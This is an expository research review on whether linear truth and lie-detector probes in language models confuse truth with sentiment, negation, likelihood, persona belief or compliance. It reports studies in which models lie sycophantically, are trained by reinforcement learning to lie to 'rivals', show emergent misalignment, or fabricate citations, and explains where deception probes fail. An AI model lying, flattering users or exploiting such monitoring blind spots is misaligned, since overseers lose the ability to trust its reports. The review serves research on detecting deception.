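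A harder case is a word that describes and evaluates at once. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "brave" and "generous" thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which convey little about what an act was like. They disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could, and that "cruel" combines a neutral description, roughly that someone causes great suffering, with a separate condemnation. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that no neutral description picks out the right acts. Surgery before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but the surgeons were not normally cruel. Someone can also cruelly keep a young person from developing a great talent without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thought that one has to understand the evaluative point of view behind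 the word to know which new cases count as cruel.

His opponents have at least two replies. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka argue that one can analyse a thick concept as a thin evaluation plus a description that leaves some of the relevant properties unspecified. Pekka Väyrynen argues that speakers normally convey condemnation by using "cruel", but that the condemnation is not part of the word's meaning.

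The dispute matters for statements such as "The guards were cruel", which a researcher might label true or false like any other. If Putnam is right, a model that lost its representation of moral evaluation would also become worse at judging whether such statements are true, whereas on Väyrynen's view it might not. Neither view settles how a model stores the description and the evaluation in "cruel", because it could use separate directions for them even if no short definition can separate them.

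### Semantic axes inside language models

In a 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce the structure that psychologists found in human ratings. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. From this survey, they kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that were single tokens. They took the words' vectors from the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its initial vector, in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each scale, they subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten antonym pairs and averaged the differences to get an axis. They then measured the cosine between each word's vector and each axis. These cosines correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

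In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine between two axes tended to be higher when people's ratings on those two scales were more strongly correlated, and the correlation between these two measures was 0.76. Three components captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 axes. The first was clearly Evaluation. The second was closer to vibrancy than to Potency, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other.

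In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) turned to the middle layers, where researchers more often look for truth and sentiment. They tested Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters on all 360 words and 32 scales, including true–untrue. They made each word's vector by averaging the model's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. These vectors matched human ratings better than the embeddings did, with correlations from just over 0.3 to above 0.8.

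They also analysed the axes themselves, without projecting words onto them. Three components explained over 45 per cent of the variance among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. If the 32 axes had been perpendicular and equal in length, three components would have explained about 9 per cent. As in the human data, the first component corresponded closely to positive–negative evaluation.

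Both studies tested whether these overlaps affect what a model does. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model whether it associated a word more with one antonym or the other, for example whether a piano was more soft or more hard. They added a vector along a different axis, such as ugly–beautiful, to the activations for "piano". This vector was about a third as long as the activation. They did not alter the activations for any other token, so the added vector could influence the answer only by changing how the model represented the piano. Steering towards "beautiful" made "soft" more likely, and across pairs of axes the size of this unintended effect was roughly proportional to the cosine between them. The 2025 experiment, which shifted a word's initial vector instead, gave the same pattern. For the most closely aligned axes in the smallest Gemma model, ratings on the unintended scale moved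 by about 10 percentage points.

Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute this to weaker steering overall rather than to more separate concepts, because steering also had far less effect on the scale they meant to change. By their comparison, the larger model was about ten times less susceptible to steering. Their explanation is reasonable, since crosstalk depends on the size of the unintended change relative to the intended one. Still, the larger model's axes were less concentrated in a few dimensions, so it may also separate the concepts somewhat better. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

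The 2025 study also bears on Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which relies on whitening to make separable concepts perpendicular. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlaps between axes carry meaning, and that whitening distorts it. This is a good argument if the goal is to predict human ratings. But people's kindness ratings may partly reflect how much they like something in general, so a direction that excludes general liking could match the ratings less well and still be a purer measure of kindness.

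Neither study shows that the truth of a statement overlaps with pleasantness. The survey asked people to rate single words from true to untrue, and a word like "army" is neither. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out the trustworthy–untrustworthy scale because it was too similar to true–untrue, which suggests that people read "true" as in "a true friend". The statement "thieves steal" is true even if "thief" is far towards the untrue end of the scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that features such as true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous may be easier to audit and control if they share a few dimensions. For factual truth, that depends on whether the axis for the word "true" aligns with the direction that separates true statements from false ones, which their study did not test.

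### How predicting text can produce a truth direction

A model could develop a truth direction by learning to predict text, without relying on pleasant words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

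Their direct evidence for this clustering comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether the article presented them as having happened. About 2.1 per cent of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as certain-false.

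The main contribution is a small model in which one can follow the mechanism step by step. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France: Paris, Churchill: British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose the model has memorized the correct attributes. If there are very many possible attributes, then knowing whether an example is a true one improves its prediction of y′ by an average of

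H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

To detect a false pair, the model compares the attribute it expects with the one it sees. After training, a token that attends to both x and y receives the sum

ζ = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(s) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

Here g(x) is the correct attribute for x, and s is the subject for which y would be correct. The vectors e and u represent tokens as inputs and as predictions, and the four coefficients are positive. For "France: Paris", s is France and g(x) is Paris, so the terms cancel in pairs. For "France: Rome", s is Italy, and nothing cancels. If all the coefficients are 1, the squared length of ζ is 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one.

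The model then normalizes the activation, rescaling it to a fixed length. Because a true pair contributes a shorter vector, rescaling magnifies everything else in the activation. This makes the model more confident about the next attribute and turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false in this model.

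They also trained a version that learned its own token vectors and attention, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but at that stage it still predicted a correct second attribute after a false first pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair. A truth direction still emerged when 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on simple factual sentences about one type of fact at a time went through the same two phases.

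Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly when it followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct completion more likely again. This fits the hypothesis, although Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that real models use exactly the same mechanism as their small model. They also treat the most frequent attribute as the true one, so their account can't distinguish truth from a common mistake.

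This mechanism doesn't involve pleasantness, but the same reasoning applies to mood, since a gloomy sentence makes further gloom more likely. When truth and pleasantness both help a model predict what comes next, it will usually predict better by tracking them separately. Suppose that half of all passages are true and half are pleasant, with a correlation of 0.6. Knowing whether a passage is true still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it is pleasant, out of a possible 1. At a correlation of 0.9, it leaves 0.29 bits. A single blended direction would be nearly as useful as two only if the correlation were very strong.

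Models could still use tone to judge whether a claim is true. Joshi and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn to recognize types of writer, some more truthful than others, partly from the writers' word choice. If unreliable writers also tend to be angrier, a model could use anger as evidence that a claim is false, even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately excluded such cues, so their results show that a truth direction can arise without them, but not how much truth directions in real language models depend on them.

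### Could reward pull good things together?

Post-training might strengthen the links. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the preferred answers. If these are usually more accurate, friendlier and less harmful, training will reinforce all three qualities together. Because each preference applies to a whole answer, the model gets little feedback on which quality mattered. But if people consistently prefer unwelcome truths to comforting falsehoods, the same process would help to separate truth from pleasantness.

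The idea that good things are tangled together gained attention in 2025, when Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code also made them give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took this as a sign that good things, including secure code, were becoming tangled up in what he called a "central preference vector". This was a conjecture about the model's internals based on its behaviour, and a model could change in several ways at once without using a single direction for all of them.

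In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Owain Evans reported that the effect appears even in models not yet trained on human preferences. At least part of the association must therefore come from something other than reward, most likely the original training text. Hoffman suggests one possible source: much of the bad code and bad conduct in that text may come from people deliberately trying to cause harm. Preference training could still strengthen the association, which researchers can check by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

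## Do truth probes pick up sentiment?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that varies the truth and pleasantness of statements independently and checks which one a truth probe tracks. Researchers have shown, however, that probes meant to detect truth can detect other things instead, including a random word, a character's opinion and obedience to an instruction. These failures show how a probe could come to detect sentiment and how researchers might test for it.

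### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any human labels, which would be unreliable on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by answering each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize the average over all questions of

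L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, this term would let the probe output 0.5 every time. The second term prevents that by pushing the smaller output towards 0.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent. CCS was also robust to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8.

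Two of the ten datasets, film reviews from IMDb and product reviews from Amazon, are sentiment-classification tasks. To do well on them, a CCS probe has to detect whether a label fits the review, not just how pleasant the review is. The two versions of each example contain the same review and differ only in whether they call its sentiment "positive" or "negative". A probe that registered only pleasantness would give both versions about the same output, which the loss penalizes. Burns and colleagues also transferred a direction trained on Amazon reviews to other datasets, including topic classification and common-sense reasoning. It averaged 71.8 per cent, which would be unlikely if it detected only pleasantness.

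### Why other properties satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these constraints. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would. For any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives two outputs that add up to 1, one of which is 0, so the loss is zero.

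Good news is a natural example, because denying bad news is good news. Asked "Did smallpox kill millions?", a probe for good news would output 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Its loss would be

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0

which is as good as a perfect truth probe's, although its answer is wrong.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" ones. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

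A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose judgement everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A third experiment asked for the topic of a text. Examples in the prompt showed Alice always giving the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the film-review experiment, for instance, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

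CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. This suggests that the logical constraint has little effect and that both methods pick out whatever difference is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once normalization has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The paper proposes a different normalization to deal with distracting features.

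According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a direction represents truth. Many things besides a model's own knowledge are also consistent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes a common concern among critics that a probe might find what is true from someone else's point of view. A model may well represent other people's beliefs, because doing so helps it predict what they write.

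None of this is evidence that truth probes tend to pick up sentiment. In the film-review experiments, the review's sentiment was the correct answer, and the probes failed because they did not track it. Sentiment could well be the most prominent difference in a set of emotionally charged questions, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test that.

### Likelihood and negation

Labels solve part of the problem, since they rule out probes that only detect random words. But a labelled probe can still learn anything that correlates with the labels. It might learn likelihood, because true statements are often more probable text than false ones. Negated sentences help to separate truth from likelihood. Text about Denver is more likely to mention the United States than Vietnam, so the false sentence "The city of Denver is not in the United States" may well be more probable than the true one "The city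 of Denver is not in Vietnam".

Marks and Tegmark tested this alternative and included negated statements in their datasets. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements still scored an AUROC of 0.98 when tested where false answers were more likely than true ones.

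Negation causes a different problem. Researchers use "polarity" for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, which has nothing to do with its emotional tone. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth takes up two dimensions instead of one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the analysis in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by writing each fact in four forms:

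- affirmative and true (AT): "The Sun is a star."
- affirmative and false (AF): "The Sun is a planet."
- negated and true (NT): "The Sun is not a planet."
- negated and false (NF): "The Sun is not a star."

Using the label for each group to stand for its mean activation, one can compute a truth direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones:

t_A = AT − AF and t_N = NT − NF

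Adding the truth direction from affirmative statements, t_A, to the one from negated statements, t_N, gives a general truth direction. Subtracting t_N from t_A gives the polarity direction, which tracks whether a claim would be true without the "not", so "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" fall on the same side. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_A and t_N had a cosine similarity of −0.415. t_A scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

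Bürger and colleagues' method, described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), requires labels for both truth and polarity. It fits a direction to each and classifies a statement by its position along both. How much truth and polarity mix depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general truth direction about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. The paper concludes that layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, was transitional.

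Of the properties researchers have varied independently of truth, polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) is probably the closest to sentiment. People rate "not" as a fairly unpleasant word, so a probe that reacts to negation could appear to react to sentiment.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors recognize falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each of which answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes separated the two sets of answers well. But the sets could be told apart by the system prompt alone, which tells the model what role to play, because every false response came with a character's prompt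 and every true one with the assistant's. When the team placed both responses after the character's prompt, several probes did worse than chance.

To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
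- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the instruction, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Examples used to train the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Both answers after the character's prompt |
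|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| The team's new mixture | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The top row shows the probe based on work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues. It performed adequately on likelihood but only slightly better than chance on persona belief, where a character's belief conflicts with the truth. On compliance, it almost always scored the answer that followed the instruction higher. Only one earlier probe scored above chance on compliance, and it scored the false answer higher in every persona-belief example.

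To remove the confounds, von Klinski and colleagues kept the affirmative and negated statements in the training data and added questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. They labelled both possible answers by factual accuracy, so in these examples the true answer always goes against the instructions and is very unlikely. They acknowledge that perfect scores on the confound tests are not surprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The 0.976 in the last column is better evidence, because the training data did not include these characters. But on the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly and scored only 0.171 with the characters, so there must be other confounds that the team has not identified. Sentiment, which they did not test, could be one of them.

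Persona belief does not always interfere with truth probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people in a given era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This is consistent with the two being represented separately, although a near-zero cosine is weak evidence.

### When two labels always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the extreme case, which he calls perfect aliasing, where truth and another property have the same value in every training example. In his game, the prompt tells the model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

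Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model until it lied on every rival trial he evaluated. He then trained a probe on ally trials only to read the true value. On rival trials, the probe's average AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them.

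On ally trials, the true value is also the answer that the game calls for, so a probe for one is exactly the same probe as a probe for the other. On rival trials, the two are opposites. It follows that

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the required answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the required answer. The labels do not determine whether a probe tracks truth or the required answer. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true value, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.815 for truth.

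The experiment is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and, since the prompt states the secret value, may be reading a stored copy. But the arithmetic holds for any two properties that always agree in training and always disagree in testing. For example, if every true statement in the training set is pleasant and every false one is unpleasant, a probe with a truth AUROC of 0.1 on unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods has a pleasantness AUROC of 0.9.

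*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the same kind of conflict to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. A probe for correctness should then rank the answers in the opposite order from a probe for the model's judgement.

### What goes into a truth direction

A truth direction may also be a blend of different directions for different subjects. Vicidomini computed separate directions for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or the maker of a product, in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The directions were arranged relative to one another in a similar way across models. This arrangement was absent at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything, so it does not come from the words alone.

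A single direction does badly on varied material. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction separating true from false scored 0.792 on one set of facts, and a full linear probe scored 0.854. On a mixture of that set and TruthfulQA, the single direction's score fell to 0.638, while the full probe still scored 0.841.

One kind of fact can also dominate the overall truth direction. In an earlier analysis of eight kinds, the overall direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for facts about continents, which pointed the opposite way from the directions for facts about languages. Vicidomini's explanation is that the kind with the largest and most consistent differences dominates. That analysis left out the full stop at the end of each sentence, so its measurements mixed the model's judgement with the identity of the last word. The exact figure may not hold with the full stop, which Vicidomini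 added later. None of the 33 kinds of fact concerns emotion, but emotionally charged facts could presumably dominate in the same way if they were mixed with neutral ones and produced larger differences.

The choice of examples can even make a probe detect something other than truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a standard direction of this kind represents "answer-ness" rather than correctness. The paper instead uses a contrast aimed specifically at correct answers, and reports that this separates right from wrong answers far better.

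### Safe and harmful statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, come closest to applying truth probes to value-laden statements. They wrote 622 pairs of one harmful and one safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They also used a second dataset of 625 pairs built only by direct negation. They added "Yes" and "No" to every statement, trained CCS probes on the activations of 16 models, and treated the probe's output as the model's belief in the statement.

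Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy at 28 per cent of layers. For smaller models, the figure was 1.6 per cent. The team also measured whether the probe treated the two statements in a pair as opposites. If s is the safe statement, h the harmful one, and ⁺ and ⁻ stand for "Yes" and "No", their Contradiction Index is

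CI = p(s⁺) p(h⁺) + p(s⁻) p(h⁻)

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, if each "No" output is one minus the corresponding "Yes" output, outputs of 0.92 for s⁺ and 0.14 for h⁺ give an index of about 0.20, while 0.85 and 0.88 give about 0.77.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed the index by an average of 0.32 in the larger models, compared with a difference of 0.07 between the two datasets of meaningful sentences. They conclude that the probes respond to meaning and not just to surface wording.

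That seems right, but the experiment does not show which meaning the probe detects. It does not label truth separately from harm, and in the examples the paper gives, the safe statements also tend to be more accurate, pleasant and socially acceptable. Taking the "not" out of "Black people are not inferior" makes the sentence false as well as harmful, so the control would disrupt a probe for either property. Since every prompt ends in "Yes" or "No", the most natural interpretation is that the probe detects agreement, meaning whether the answer endorses a statement that the model would endorse. The model might reject a statement because it is false, harmful or unpleasant. The CCS loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so good separation alone cannot show which statement in a pair the model accepts.

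Separating truth from sentiment would be easier with statements that are true but unflattering, such as "Some women have been bad leaders", or flattering but false, such as "No woman has ever made a mistake as a leader".

### How to test for sentiment

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists negative sentiment, role-play and high-stakes vocabulary among the cues that might trigger a deception probe. The researchers recommend matching examples for tone, but they did not test sentiment on its own. They ran two existing deception probes on responses that contained falsehoods but were not meant to deceive. The probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of responses as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers or reciting an actor's line.

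A comparison with paraphrases and translations suggests that unpleasant content was not the main cause. The recitals reused deceptive lines from an earlier dataset, such as a student's excuse about a grandmother's urgent surgery. When the model had to paraphrase or translate lines from the same dataset, which should largely preserve their mood, the probes flagged fewer than 36 per cent. This is only indirect evidence, since the prompts and the wording also differed.

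A direct test would need to vary truth and pleasantness independently, as in the earlier set of sentences about disease, where "Smallpox killed millions" is true but unpleasant and "Every cancer has been cured" is false but pleasant. A real experiment would use several hundred such statements, with pleasantness ratings from people. It would include statements with and without negation for each combination of truth and pleasantness, and match the groups for topic, length and familiarity. Familiarity may be difficult to match because pleasant and unpleasant falsehoods can differ in how absurd they sound.

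Emotionally neutral statements, such as those about where cities are located, would be the best training examples for the truth probe. Pleasantness barely varies among them, so the probe is unlikely to learn it from these examples. If the probe still scored pleasant statements higher than unpleasant ones, the more likely explanation would be that the model itself mixes truth with pleasantness. A second probe, trained on examples where most true statements are pleasant, would show whether the test can detect when a probe has learned pleasantness from its training data.

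The choice of score matters too. A probe that detects nothing but pleasantness would have a truth AUROC of about 0.5 over the whole crossed set, which looks like a probe that has learned nothing. Two narrower comparisons are more informative. The table gives the expected AUROCs in the toy model of truth and sentiment, with a noise variance of 0.1:

| Probe | Unpleasant truths ranked above pleasant falsehoods | Pleasant truths ranked above unpleasant truths |
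|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Truth plus 0.6 × pleasantness | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Pleasantness only | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The mixed probe scores 0.94 on truth even when truth and pleasantness conflict, which would satisfy most researchers. Only the comparison among true statements shows that the probe also separates pleasant statements from unpleasant ones almost perfectly. High accuracy on truth, even where truth and sentiment conflict, is therefore not enough to show that existing probes ignore sentiment.

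## Is ethical rightness represented as a kind of truth?

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain facts can also tell correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones, and that a probe trained on moral verdicts works on facts too. One possible explanation is that language models represent rightness as a kind of truth. Another is that the probe detects whether a statement is correct, and "This is wrong", said of a theft, is a correct statement just as "Paris is the capital of France" is. In that case, the model might represent the goodness of the act itself quite differently.

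### Five kinds of truth

The experiments use definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. For the first four kinds, the AI model Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims. It then made them false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and the team removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand. Each of these kinds has about 1,200 statements, half of them true. Some examples, slightly shortened:

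| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

The 4,000 ethical items come from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios. In these items, the user describes an act, such as "I told the jury the correct information", and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". For the other kinds, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the statement. In both formats, the probe reads the activations for the assistant's reply, so for ethical items it reads a verdict on the act. This detail is in the paper's appendix. The main text gives only the act as an example, which makes it look as though a good act counts as a true statement.

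Ying and colleagues worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and repeated key tests on four smaller Llama and Qwen models. Their probe is a logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply, taken from layer 33 in the largest model. They chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best between the kinds of truth, so their results are probably close to the best transfer such probes can achieve.

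### Where transfer works and where it fails

Each probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and also worked well on the other four kinds. Probes trained on facts therefore worked on moral verdicts, and vice versa.

Some of the transfer among the first four kinds may come from how Gemini wrote the false statements. It made some of them false by adding "not", so a probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would do slightly better on all four. That can't explain the transfer to ethical items, because such a probe would classify "This is not wrong" as false even when the act is harmless.

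The probes failed on sycophantic lying. To collect examples, the team asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user, the reply counted as a lie. Llama 3.3 did this on 8.5 per cent of questions. The honest examples had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the answer the model had given first. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing the lies from the honest replies.

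The probes did about as badly on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Here the paper counts true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A perfect detector of factual truth would score 0, and a perfect detector of what the user expects would score 1. The probes' score of about 0.55 suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

In the reverse test, a probe trained on the dishonest-instruction examples scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. The low score partly reflects how the training examples were labelled. Swapping "true" and "false" in the training data would raise it to about 0.72, which is moderate transfer of factual truth.

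A probe trained on all the datasets together succeeded, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist. But the probe learned to score true statements high in ordinary contexts and low after the dishonest instruction, so it can't be tracking factual truth alone.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found another limit to transfer. A probe trained on 4,026 true and false answers to general and scientific questions scored 0.947 on new statements of the same type, but 0.434 on real and fabricated citations. A probe trained on citations scored about 0.89 on the same task.

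### From general to specific directions

Ying and colleagues explain these mixed results with their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one dataset may learn a mixture of these directions, so it can transfer well even if domain-specific directions exist, or badly even if general ones do.

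To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, they used a procedure with two stages:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together. Remove its direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This gives a series of general directions, all at right angles to one another.
2. Keep those directions out of the activations and repeat the process on one dataset at a time. This gives directions specific to each dataset.

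Between these stages, they also removed directions shared by smaller groups, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements. The main text lists 14 shared directions in total, but the appendix gives detailed results after 21 were removed.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. Most second-stage directions were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

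The general directions are the more convincing result. A direction that works on only one dataset could simply reflect a quirk of that dataset that the probe learned. In the ethical set, for example, certain phrases might happen to go with one verdict. The procedure removes whatever the datasets share, so what remains is more likely to include such quirks.

A baseline that uses only wording could help identify them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies one to Marks and Tegmark's experiments by training a classifier on short sequences of words, without access to the model's activations. On one transfer test, from size comparisons to Spanish–English translations, this classifier scored 0.49 and the published truth probes scored 0.97. The same comparison for the ethical items would show how much their wording contributes.

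### Erasing one kind of truth

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time from the activations, using a method that prevents any linear probe from recovering it, and then trained new probes. When they erased a factual kind, such as empirical truth, new probes for it scored about 0.5, but new probes for ethical verdicts remained almost perfect. Erasing ethical truth barely affected new probes for the factual kinds.

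This shows that each kind has some information of its own, but not that the kinds are separate. Suppose that factual statements sit at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, and moral verdicts at (1, 1) if correct and (−1, −1) if incorrect. A factual probe uses the first number, and a moral probe adds the two numbers. Each works perfectly on the other's examples. Erasing the factual direction sets the first number to zero, but the second still separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Erasing the moral direction moves the factual statements to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which a new probe can tell apart. Each kind can still be decoded after the other is erased, even though the first number encodes both in the same way.

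Transfer after erasure is more informative. The new probes still worked on some other kinds of statement but failed completely on others, and which ones failed depended on both which kind had been erased and which kind the probes were trained on. We would expect a more uniform pattern if all the datasets relied on a single truth direction.

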